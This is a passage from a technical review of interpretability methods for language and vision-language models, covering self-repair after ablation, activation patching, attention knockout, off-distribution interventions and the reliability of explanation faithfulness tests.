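Rushing and Nanda studied individual attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text instead of selected facts. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the response was larger than the head's original effect, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. By a rough estimate, the normalization step alone made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.

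The reference value also affected the repair. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in the small model Pythia-160M, using the words where its direct effect was largest. Resample ablation of the head made the normalization step amplify the other contributions for 91% of these words, compared with 99% for mean ablation and 100% for zero ablation. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization factor fixed. They also warn that some self-repair may be a by-product of putting the model in states that no input could produce.

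### Finding the backups

If one component can replace another, removing each separately may make both look unimportant, as with the photograph and the noun in the earlier banana example. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for attention heads that become important only after others are gone. They first choose a set of primary heads, S, and then score every other head u by

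Growth(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present

One test of ablation used a well-studied behaviour of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had identified three primary heads that help write the name and eight backup heads. Removing the three primary heads lowers the lead of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits.

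Gong and colleagues ranked the other 141 heads in three ways and checked how well each ranking separated the eight known backups from the rest. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave an AUC of 0.60, not much better than chance. Ranking them by their effect after the primary heads were removed gave 0.76, and ranking them by how much their effect grew after that removal gave 0.94.

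A control experiment suggests that the growth depends on which heads they removed. When they replaced the primary heads with 16 other sets of three heads, whose removal did similar damage and changed the output by a similar amount, the AUC averaged only 0.40. They also tested whether the highest-ranked heads compensated for the loss of the primary heads. After removing the primary heads, they held the top eight at their outputs from the ordinary run, which prevented those eight from compensating. The lead of "Mary" fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held random heads instead, although the random result varied widely.

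The AUC of 0.94 probably overstates how well the method would work elsewhere. Earlier researchers had identified the backups largely by how their outputs changed after the same removal, so the method measures nearly the same property that defined them. On twelve tests covering four kinds of mechanism, the rank correlation between growth and measured repair averaged only 0.12, though it was positive in eleven. Researchers also need to know the primary heads before they can use the method. In a VLM, that could mean first finding the heads that carry the banana's colour.

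### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to repair the damage from an ablation are usually already working against the ablated component in the ordinary run, rather than lying dormant until the ablation activates them. Removing the ablated component's signal also removes their opposition to it, so how much repair a researcher sees depends on how far the ablation moved the signal.

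To measure this, they used pairs of statements that differ in one fact, so that one is true and the other false. Let m be the midpoint between a component's outputs for the two statements, and Δ the output for the other statement minus the output for this one. Replacing the component's output with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the run unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the true and false statements, and −1 reverses it. Suppose a neuron's output is 6 for the true statement and 2 for the false one. For the true statement, m = 4 and Δ = −4, so replacing the output with 4 gives a dose of 0, and replacing it with zero (zero ablation) gives a dose of −2. If the outputs were 4.5 and 3.5 instead, zero ablation would give a dose of −8. Zero ablation can therefore be much stronger for one pair of statements than for another.

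Ahmad and colleagues propose that a later component's contribution is linear in λ, equal to own + γλ. They call a component with a negative γ a counterweight. Suppose the example head, with its direct effect of 0.5, contributes 0.5λ and a counterweight contributes −0.3λ.

| Dose λ | Head | Counterweight | Sum | Fall in the logit | Apparent self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | – | – |
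| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A dose of 0 reproduces the earlier result, in which ablation causes a drop of 0.2 and self-repair appears to be 0.3. Reversing the signal doubles the apparent repair, even though the counterweight follows the same rule throughout.

Ahmad and colleagues tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the difference between true and false answers. Of 81 later units that these neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. A backup that switched on only after its partner failed would produce a sudden change rather than a steady one.

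The name-writing heads in GPT-2 small show why the intermediate doses matter. When Gong and colleagues removed the primary heads, the combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. These two measurements can't show whether the increase of 1.11 is new help or the end of opposition, because a straight line fits any two points. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in this circuit at different doses and found that seven, all counterweights, followed their rule. Gong and colleagues' control is compatible with this, because a counterweight tied to the primary heads need not respond when other heads are removed.

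The dose account explains many of these cases well, but the evidence for it is narrow. The main experiments cover one true-or-false task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because their effects on words such as "true" and "false" were easy to recognize. The straight-line relationship also fails when the dose goes far beyond −1, as it can with zero ablation. Three of the ten heads in GPT-2 small did not follow the rule.

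Self-repair makes negative results in VLMs particularly hard to interpret. Mann and colleagues disabled 1,000 units in PaliGemma with almost no loss of accuracy, but later layers might have compensated. Lietzow and colleagues' result is more informative because setting attention heads to zero mainly changed answers that gave an object's usual colour. This may have been a drastic intervention, but general damage to the network should also have affected answers that gave the colour in the picture.

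## Can swapping internal states show which route a model uses?

Ablation removes information, and a network that loses one source may use another. Activation patching instead replaces states with those from a run on another image, and the answer indicates which image the model was relying on at that point. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched the image positions to change the colour a model reported. Patching can also trace the colour information after it moves to other positions.

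### Two bananas and one question

Suppose we ask a VLM "What color is this banana?" and want to know which positions hold the color at layer 12. We need a photograph of a yellow banana and one of a blue banana.

1. Run the model on the blue banana and save the hidden state at every position in every layer.
2. Start a run on the yellow banana with the same question.
3. At layer 12, overwrite the states at the image positions with the saved ones, and leave the other positions alone.
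4. Let the later layers run, and record the probability of "blue".

The restoration score compares this probability with the two undisturbed runs:

Restoration = [P(blue, patched run) − P(blue, yellow run)] / [P(blue, blue run) − P(blue, yellow run)]

If "blue" has a probability of 0.02 for the yellow banana, 0.92 for the blue one and 0.74 after the patch, the score is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.8. A score of 0 means that the patch did not change the probability of "blue", and 1 means that "blue" became as likely as it was for the blue banana.

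We can then repeat the test at other layers, and for the question positions and the last position. If the image positions score 1 at layer 12 and 0 at layer 20, attention has copied the colour to other positions between those layers. If the question positions score 1 at layer 20, the colour probably travelled through the question. If the question positions score 0 at every layer, the last position probably read the colour directly from the image positions.

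### Restoring a state or corrupting one

Researchers often call the run with the right answer clean and the other run corrupted. As Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, the direction of the patch determines what it tests. Copying clean states into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to bring the answer back. Copying corrupted states into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. The two directions can give opposite results, depending on whether the image and text positions are redundant or work together:

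| Patch at the image positions | Image or text states are enough | Image and text states are both necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Clean states into the corrupted run | Answer returns | Answer does not return |
| Corrupted states into the clean run | Answer survives | Answer disappears |

When states are redundant, the image states would seem decisive to a researcher who tried only the first patch and irrelevant to one who tried only the second.

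Researchers can also swap states between two ordinary runs. Lietzow and colleagues kept the picture of the recoloured strawberry fixed and changed the question from its colour "here" to its colour "usually". They then copied the last position's state from each run into the other. States from the "here" run changed half of the answers in the "usually" run 3 to 19 layers earlier than the reverse patch, depending on the model. This fits their view that these models follow the image by default.

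### Why NOTICE replaced Gaussian noise

An early patching study of VLMs created its corrupted runs by adding Gaussian noise to the image embeddings. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) objected in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* that noise makes the input unnatural, and cited evidence from text-only models that it can produce illusory patching results. Their method, NOTICE, instead uses pairs of meaningful images that differ in one property. For example, one image shows a puppy lying on grass and the other a goat lying on grass, and the model must choose which of the two animals is shown.

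The choice of corruption changed which parts of the network looked important. For feed-forward layers in BLIP and LLaVA, image pairs highlighted the early and middle layers, while noise highlighted only the last layer. Pairs made with an image generator gave much the same pattern in BLIP as pairs of real photographs.

Golovanevsky and colleagues consider the image pairs more reliable partly because the results resemble those from swapping words, and because earlier studies also found middle layers important. Agreement with expectations is no substitute for testing the method on a network whose workings are known. The comparison does show that a patching result can depend heavily on how the researcher corrupted the input.

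A photograph of a puppy and one of a goat may also differ in posture, lighting and background. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) therefore edited only the relevant region of a photograph and discarded about 10% of the edits after manual inspection. They found that in LLaVA and InstructBLIP, objects mattered mainly in layers 5–10, and attributes and relationships in layers 9–15.

The layer where a patch works thus depends on what differs between the pictures, and patching can trace only that difference. If both pictures show a banana on a table, swapping states between them cannot show how the model recognized the banana or the table.

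### Two knockout studies, two routes

Information about the image can reach the last position directly, or it can pass into the question positions first. Attention knockout tests these routes by adding a mask M to the attention scores:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M)

Setting an entry of M to −∞ gives that connection a weight of zero, and the softmax redistributes the weight among the remaining connections.

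Zhang and colleagues blocked attention connections in LLaVA-1.5-13B, nine layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell on six types of GQA question. Stopping the question positions from attending to the image in the first few layers lowered the probability by about 60% on average. Doing the same around layer 10 lowered it by about 21% on four of the question types. Stopping the last position from attending to the question in the middle layers lowered the probability by up to about 30%. Stopping the last position from attending to the image had little effect on most question types. Zhang and colleagues concluded that visual information reaches the answer through the question.

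Neo and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they tested LLaVA 1.5 on 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?" They blocked attention from the last position to an object's tokens and their immediate neighbours. The model kept 82% of its performance when they blocked this attention in the middle-to-late layers, and 67% when they blocked it in all layers. They inferred that the last position extracts information about the object directly from its visual tokens.

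These results conflict less than the conclusions do. Neo and colleagues did not block the route from the image to the question. The 67% that survived without the direct connection may well have used that route, although the last position could also still attend to the rest of the image. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids choosing between the routes by using a knockout that stops every later token from attending to the object. In LLaVA models, this knockout hurt performance in the early to middle layers and had little effect in later ones. It helps show when information leaves the object's tokens, but not where it goes.

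### Which states determine the answer?

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) used patching to compare the two routes, mainly in Qwen3-VL-4B. The tasks were object recognition, localization (finding an object in the picture), and relations (describing where one object was relative to another). Each task had a version with coloured shapes on a white background and a version with photographs.

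Salazar and colleagues paired pictures for which the same question had different answers. For the shapes, they changed only the relevant feature, such as position. For the spatial tasks with photographs, they flipped the picture horizontally, so "left" became "right". They kept a pair only if the model answered correctly for both pictures.

They then ran the model on one picture while overwriting the question states in every layer with those from the other picture, so that the image positions supported one answer and the question positions another. For recognition, the answer followed the image positions in 100% of cases with shapes and 96.7% with photographs. For relations, it followed the question positions in 98% of cases with shapes and 91.4% with photographs. For localization, it followed the image positions in every case with shapes, but the question positions in 89.9% of cases with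 photographs.

Patching one layer at a time gave consistent results. For relations, the image states determined the answer in the early layers, the question states in the middle ones, and the last position after that. For recognition, patching the question states had no effect in any layer, while patching the image states still had an effect deep into the network. Salazar and colleagues conclude that recognition uses the direct route and relations use the route through the question.

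The prompt can also change the route. When the prompt for the recognition task listed the possible answers, patching the question states had a substantial effect in the middle layers. This may help explain why the knockout studies disagree, since three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types include the options, as in "bed or door?", whereas Neo and colleagues asked open questions about objects. Rewording the question without changing the task did not change the dominant route. The dominant routes were also the same in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL.

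The contrast between the two kinds of localization is harder to interpret. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a photograph, the model must first find the object among distractors. But the pairs also differ, since one kind moves a single shape and the other flips an entire scene. Testing flipped pictures of single shapes would separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of the pairing.

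### Blocking the usual route

Salazar and colleagues next blocked each connection in every layer. The table shows the resulting changes in accuracy, in percentage points, beside the patching results.

| Task and pictures | Answers following the question states | Image to last position blocked | Image to question blocked | Question to last position blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
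| Recognition, photographs | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations, shapes | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Relations, photographs | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localization, shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localization, photographs | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

The patching results suggest that recognition usually relies on the direct route, although the knockout results alone would suggest that this route plays no part. Salazar and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to rerouting: when they block the direct connection, the model answers from visual information that has already reached the question positions.

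To test whether the question positions hold enough information to answer, they gave the model an image of random noise and inserted the question states from the original picture. The model always answered correctly with shapes. With photographs, it was correct in 81.9% of cases for recognition and about 95% for the spatial tasks. Recognition accuracy rose to 91.7% when they replaced the noise with a black or white image, so the result depends on the reference value here too.

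Salazar and colleagues conclude that ablation can show what a model could do, which may differ from what it normally does. They recommend patching between pairs to find the route a model uses, knockouts to test whether that route is necessary, and the noise-image test to check whether the question states are sufficient on their own. In text-only models, self-repair usually makes up for only part of the damage, but in this study the fallback preserved nearly all of the accuracy.

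The evidence for a fallback is strong, but the evidence that recognition normally uses a direct connection is incomplete. Salazar and colleagues never patched or blocked the template tokens, which mark the parts of a conversation. Some of these tokens are between the question and the last position, so they could collect information from the image and pass it on. In the patching experiment, this would look the same as the direct route, and blocking the direct connection would then do no harm even if the model didn't reroute the information. Salazar and colleagues mention that these tokens may explain why blocking the question from the last position had so little effect on relations. Patching the tokens would test both possibilities.

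Another problem is that patching and attention blocking gave conflicting results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Patching suggested that this model, too, recognizes shapes without going through the question. But blocking attention from the question to the image lowered its accuracy from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image, whereas blocking the direct connection lowered it by only 0.5 points. The question positions may collect general information about the picture that the model needs to answer. Two pictures that differ only in the shape they show would share this information, so patching could not detect it. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that the large early drop in LLaVA came mostly from image patches outside the objects in the question.

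### Where restoring the image stops working

Bhutani and colleagues measured how late in a network clean image states can still correct a wrong answer. They degraded pictures with blur, noise or low light and kept those for which a model answered correctly on the clean version but not on the degraded one. They then ran the model on the degraded picture and replaced the states at all the image positions in one layer with those from the clean picture.

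Let R(ℓ) be the share of these wrong answers that become correct after a patch at layer ℓ, and R(in) the share after a patch at the input to the language model. The *repair limit* is the first layer where

R(ℓ) / R(in) < 0.5

They also restored the states at every position after the image, including the question and the last position. The table gives results for seven models on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions. Fractional layer values come from interpolation.

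| Model | Layers | Restoring text states begins to work | Restoring image states stops working | Width of the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 8.7 | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Idefics3-8B | 32 | 8.6 | 10.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 9.6 | 13.0 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | 12.3 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Mistral 3.1-24B | 40 | 13.1 | 15.6 | 2.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | 14.1 | 17.4 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 48 | 22.0 | 26.4 | 4.4 |

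Restoring the image states stopped working between 31% and 55% of the way through the language model. At the first layer tested, restoring the image states repaired 92–100% of the answers, and restoring the text states repaired 1–3%. By the last layer tested, restoring the image states repaired at most 2%, and restoring the text states repaired at least 99%.

In the overlap, which Bhutani and colleagues call a redundancy band, either group of states can repair many of the answers. Corrupting the image states in a clean run would do little damage there, even though restoring them in a degraded run would often recover the answer. The band's boundaries mark where each patch works in half of the cases, so even inside the band, one or both patches may fail for some pictures.

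Bhutani and colleagues also point out that corrupting all the image states in a clean run is the same experiment as restoring all the text states in a degraded run. Either way, the later layers receive degraded image states and clean text states:

Clean run + degraded image states = degraded run + clean text states

A study that reported both results as independent confirmation would be counting one result twice.

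The band may explain why knockout and patching can give different timings. For Gemma on MMBench, blocking attention from the text to the image no longer affected most answers after about layer 22, roughly where the text states became sufficient. Restoring the image states kept working for another four layers. The uncertainty is too large to establish this gap under all three kinds of degradation, and the gap did not appear on GQA. In LLaVA, the two measures gave nearly the same layer, about layer 10.

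These boundaries show only when the image states lose their influence. They do not distinguish the direct route from the one through the question, because the text group includes the last position. The boundaries might also differ for photographs that are really dark rather than artificially darkened. When Bhutani and colleagues replaced the image states with states from a gray picture, the answer stopped depending on the image more than two layers earlier for real dark photographs than for clean ones.

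Information stayed readable after it had stopped affecting the answer. At the deepest layer tested in five of the models, restoring the image states repaired at most 1.2% of answers. Linear probes on the image states were still 79–89% as accurate for degraded pictures as for clean ones. The logit lens likewise retained 67–98% of its accuracy past the repair limit, depending on the model and the decoded position.

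### Combinations that no input would produce

Patching is itself a perturbation. In the banana example, the patched run combines image states from a blue banana with question states from a yellow one, and no photograph would produce that combination. Copying every position in a layer would avoid the mixture, but it would only reproduce the blue-banana run from that layer on. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that such a patch has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input, so it cannot show which positions matter. (In Qwen3-VL, this equivalence would hold only after the first three layers, where the model adds further image features.) To locate information, patching has to copy only some of the positions, which creates a mixture.

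The mixture makes the Pathways results less conclusive about the ordinary run. In recognition, the question states and the image states each held enough information to answer. When Salazar and colleagues made them disagree, the model's answer followed the image states. In an ordinary run they agree, so the model could combine them, much as it could combine the colour of a yellow banana with general knowledge about bananas. Patching shows which source has priority in a conflict, which is good evidence of what the model uses in an ordinary run but not a direct observation of it.

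Salazar and colleagues' score can also miss a smaller contribution because it uses probabilities. Suppose "circle" leads "star" by 10 logits for one picture and trails by 10 for the other. If patching the question states cuts the lead from 10 to 6, it recovers 20% of the difference in logits. But the probability of "star" rises only from about 0.005% to 0.25%, which gives a restoration score of about 0.002. A result of "no effect" therefore does not rule out a logit shift of this size. Lietzow and colleagues avoid the problem by using logit differences.

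Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that patching can easily produce states outside a network's natural range. Suppose a network's states for some class all lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Combining the horizontal coordinate of a state at (1, 0) with the vertical coordinate of a state at (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. They prove that this can happen for almost any shape, and they found such divergence in three common methods for intervening on real language models.

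Divergence is harmless if it does not affect later layers, but it can activate a pathway that is inactive for natural inputs. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network with two classes, A and B, and added the average difference between the classes to the states for B. The network output "A", as expected from a successful patch. For one of the two B inputs, however, the entire score came from a unit that was zero for every natural input. Forcing the patched state back into the natural range for A removed the effect.

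The software library described in *reward-lens* (2026) can screen some patches for this fault. It records the usual range of each component's activations and flags a patch that falls far outside it. If the patch also has at least 10% of the original effect, the library treats the divergence as potentially harmful. This check would miss the mixture in the banana example, because each group of states is normal by itself and only the combination is new.

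### Patching one direction inside a state

Researchers sometimes copy only part of a state, such as a direction thought to represent colour. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that such a patch can succeed by activating a dormant part of the network. A network with three hidden units is enough to show how. For an input x, let the units be

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

and let the output be 2h₂ + h₃. The network ignores h₁, and h₂ is always zero, so only h₃ carries the input to the output. Now take a run with x = 3 and patch it from a run with x = 5, but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The difference of 2 in h₁ spreads over both units, and the state changes from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, exactly as if the patch had found the unit that carries the input.

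The paper suggests removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the output and patching again. Here that leaves h₂, which is zero in both runs, so the new patch does nothing, revealing the illusion.

The risk grows when researchers train the direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction until patching it produces the desired answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that on one benchmark for language models, patching a DAS direction typically had two to three times the effect of patching the whole state. They show that, to a first approximation, the effects of separate parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one direction has three times the effect of the whole state, the rest of the state must therefore shift the answer the opposite way by about twice the whole state's effect. When they trained DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input instead of maximizing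 the probability of the desired answer, most of the excess disappeared in the 14 models they tested.

A larger effect is therefore not evidence that a learned direction is closer to what the network uses. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing a learned direction's effect with the effect of copying the whole state, which requires no training. Salazar et al. and Bhutani et al. copied whole states, so their results do not have this particular problem.

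## Which methods succeed when they are tested?

Researchers usually have no independent way to find out what a model relied on, so they test an explanation by perturbing the input. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) notes that most quantitative tests of faithfulness remove or keep parts of the input according to the explanation's scores and measure the change in the output. The insertion and deletion tests both work this way.

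These tests therefore have the same faults as perturbation methods. Realistic fills, such as those in FUD, can reduce the problems caused by reference values, but not those caused by redundancy.

### Testing masks with masks

Sometimes a method and its test are nearly the same calculation. A measure called infidelity compares the change in output that an explanation predicts with the change that occurs:

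Infidelity = average of (φ · δ − [s(x) − s(x − δ)])²

Here δ is a change to the input x, φ holds the attributions, and s is the model's score. If each δ removes one part of the input, infidelity is zero when every part's attribution equals the drop in score from removing that part. Simple occlusion hides one part at a time and uses the drop as the attribution, so its infidelity is zero whether or not the drops reflect what the model normally uses. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) shows that many existing methods minimise infidelity, each for its own kind of perturbation. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) similarly criticises some tests for mainly measuring how closely an explanation method resembles the test.

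Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, used masking at three stages. They chose a gradient-weighted version of attention rollout because its rankings did best on a masking test. They then set features to zero to find pairs of patches and words that interact. Finally, they masked the top pairs. This hurt performance more than masking random pairs, which they took as evidence that the top pairs were causally relevant. The random pairs are a useful control, but if masked features are strange inputs for the model, the same error could affect every stage, and agreement between the stages would not reveal it.

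Two reasonable tests can also rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for infidelity and two other common measures:

Comprehensiveness = s(whole input) − s(input without the selected parts)

Sufficiency = s(whole input) − s(selected parts only)

A good explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score. Suppose a photograph shows two bananas in a bowl, and a classifier gives "fruit" a probability of 0.9. Either banana alone contributes 0.6, adding the other changes nothing, and the bowl contributes 0.3. One explanation selects the left banana and another selects the bowl.

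| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Left banana | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Bowl | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |

Comprehensiveness favours the bowl, while sufficiency favours the banana. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is simply wrong, because "accurately represents the model's behaviour" leaves open which comparisons matter. Researchers therefore have to justify their choice of test by the purpose of the explanation, not only by showing that the test gives reliable scores. They also have to choose the test's settings. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) identifies at least three in a typical faithfulness test and warns that these choices make the results easy to manipulate.

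### Redundancy and the synergy benchmark

Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, show what redundancy does to the insertion and deletion tests. Let f be the model's confidence in its answer, I the image and T the text. If Iₖ is the fraction k of patches that an explanation ranks highest, the scores for the image are

Deletion = ∫ f(I without Iₖ, T) dk

Insertion = ∫ f(Iₖ only, T) dk

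with k running from 0 to 1. As before, a good explanation has low deletion and high insertion. Now suppose the model is fully confident and can answer from either modality alone. The text is always present, so f is 1 at every step, whichever patches are missing. Both integrals equal 1. A perfect explanation therefore gets the worst possible deletion score, and a random one gets a perfect insertion score.

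Something like this happens in practice. Ky and colleagues scored eight explanation methods and a random ranking by subtracting each one's deletion score from its insertion score. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B on RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, all nine image scores were between −0.003 and 0.007. Redundant text may not be the only reason these scores are near zero, because hiding parts of a photograph should not change a model's "no" answer about an absent object.

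Ky and colleagues also ranked the methods separately by their image scores and their text scores. The two rankings were unrelated overall, with a Kendall correlation of −0.06 (1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse). The correlation was 0.22 on RePOPE and 0.50 on MMStar, a benchmark designed to require the image. Ky and colleagues see this as a collapse of the evaluation, but the rankings could disagree even if both tests worked perfectly, because a method can be good at ranking image patches and bad at ranking words.

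Their alternative measures how much the top-ranked patches and words interact. With ∅ for a fully masked modality, they compute

Synergy on insertion = f(Iₖ, Tₖ) − f(Iₖ, ∅) − f(∅, Tₖ) + f(∅, ∅)

and the corresponding quantity as they delete the top-ranked parts from the full input. The final score averages both over k. This is the interaction formula from the earlier banana example, applied to a growing set of patches and words.

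The new score handles synergy well but not redundancy. Suppose only one image patch and one word matter. The banana case shows redundancy because either one is enough for the answer, while the cup case shows synergy because the model needs both. The values in the table are calculated from the formulas, and those for the random ranking are averages over many orders.

| Case | Ranking | Image deletion (low is good) | Image insertion (high is good) | Synergy score (high is good) |
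|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Important parts first | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Banana | Random | 1 | 1 | −⅓ |
| Banana | Important parts last | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cup | Important parts first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cup | Random | ½ | ½ | ⅓ |
| Cup | Important parts last | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the banana, insertion and deletion can't distinguish the three rankings, and the synergy score puts them in the wrong order. Ky and colleagues reduce this problem by using datasets designed to discourage answers from the text alone. The synergy score also can't evaluate explanations of a model that uses only one modality, such as the pneumonia model that looks only for "cough", because it gives every ranking zero.

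The table below gives each method's average advantage over a random ranking, estimated with a statistical model that accounts for differences between VLMs, datasets and questions. LLaVA-CAM and TAM are the two methods designed for VLMs. Grad-CAM is an older method that weights a layer's activations by their gradients.

| Method | Overall | RePOPE | CVBench | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.030 | 0.032 |
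| Attention rollout | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| Input × gradient | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| TAM | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.017 |

AttnLRP and rollout beat both VLM-specific methods on every dataset. Ky and colleagues suspect that the VLM-specific methods work like object detectors, highlighting what a person would expect to see. But the evidence that AttnLRP is the best method is weak, since it came first only on RePOPE. Its average score was 0.102, compared with 0.073 for a random ranking, and scores typically varied by more than 0.1 from one question to the next. Plain rollout did almost as well, although it produces the same map whichever answer it explains. Methods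 may therefore score well mostly by finding informative patches and words, rather than the reasons for a particular answer.

The results also depend on the implementations. Ky and colleagues had to omit a rule that AttnLRP's developers recommend for image encoders, because it caused numerical errors, so AttnLRP might do better with that rule included. They also approximated Integrated Gradients with only five steps.

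This benchmark has the same circularity, because it heavily blurs image patches and replaces words with padding tokens. To validate the score, Ky and colleagues compared it with a more exact Shapley interaction index on 200 examples and found a rank correlation of 0.92. The index took 281 seconds per example and the new score took 11. But the index also relies on masked inputs, so the agreement shows that the score is a fast, close approximation of another perturbation measure, not that either one tracks what the model uses.

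### X-rays with verified evidence

A benchmark that defines the right answer differently produced nearly the opposite order. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, began with X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around medical findings. They asked six open VLMs whether each finding was present and kept a question only if it passed three checks:

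1. The model answered correctly.
2. The answer changed when an image-editing model removed the finding from the box.
3. The answer stayed the same when the same editor altered the rest of the X-ray.

This left 1,880 examples in which the model answered without written reasoning. The table shows how well each method's highlighted area matched the expert's box, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover together.

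| Method | Kind | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | Internal | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| LRP | Internal | 5.7% | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | Internal | 11.7% | 9.4% | 13.1% |
| Grad-CAM | Internal | 34.5% | 8.5% | 20.3% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | Internal | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
| RISE | Perturbation | 19.2% | 10.1% | 16.8% |
| Occlusion | Perturbation | 22.2% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
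| MedFocus | Perturbation | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% |

Rollout and LRP came last here, although related methods did best on the synergy benchmark. The studies differ in many ways, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Xiong and colleagues cite the original 2015 LRP method rather than AttnLRP. They also measure how well a method outlines a region, which depends on how they turn its map into boxes, so a map that ranks patches usefully can still produce a poor outline.

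Gradient-weighted attention did well, probably because it selected almost the whole X-ray. Its boxes covered at least 99.9% of the correct area on all three datasets but were far too large. This was enough to beat every existing method in the study on ImaGenome.

Tuning the threshold for turning maps into boxes reversed the ranking of Integrated Gradients, an internal method, and occlusion, a perturbation method. With a single fixed threshold, occlusion averaged 20.4% and Integrated Gradients 13.2%. With thresholds tuned for each method and VLM, occlusion averaged 25.8% and Integrated Gradients 26.4%.

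MedFocus, Xiong and colleagues' own method, outlines 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung, blacks out each one and some combinations of them, and selects whichever lowers the probability of the model's answer most. It led the next best method by 15 points on ImaGenome, the source of its list of regions, but by only 1.2 on VinDr-CXR. Replacing its black boxes with fills from the image editor that defined the correct answers lowered its average from 37.9% to 32.3%. The test therefore doesn't simply favour methods that copy its procedure, and a more realistic fill is not always better for finding the region a model's answer depends on.

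The three checks also make the benchmark unrepresentative. Only 2.3% of the questions passed them for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The excluded questions include some that the model still answered correctly after the finding was removed, perhaps because of redundancy, and explanations are hardest to test in these cases.

### High scores by another route

In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) examined what happens inside a network during an insertion test. A partly masked photograph might restore the original answer by activating features unrelated to the original prediction, which would give a misleading explanation a high insertion score. They studied only image classifiers, so their results show a weakness in the test rather than how VLMs behave.

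EQO was designed to get the highest possible insertion score. It uses gradient descent to adjust five soft masks, each keeping a different amount of the photograph, to maximise the score for the predicted class. Each smaller mask has to fit inside the next larger one, and the average of the five masks ranks the pixels.

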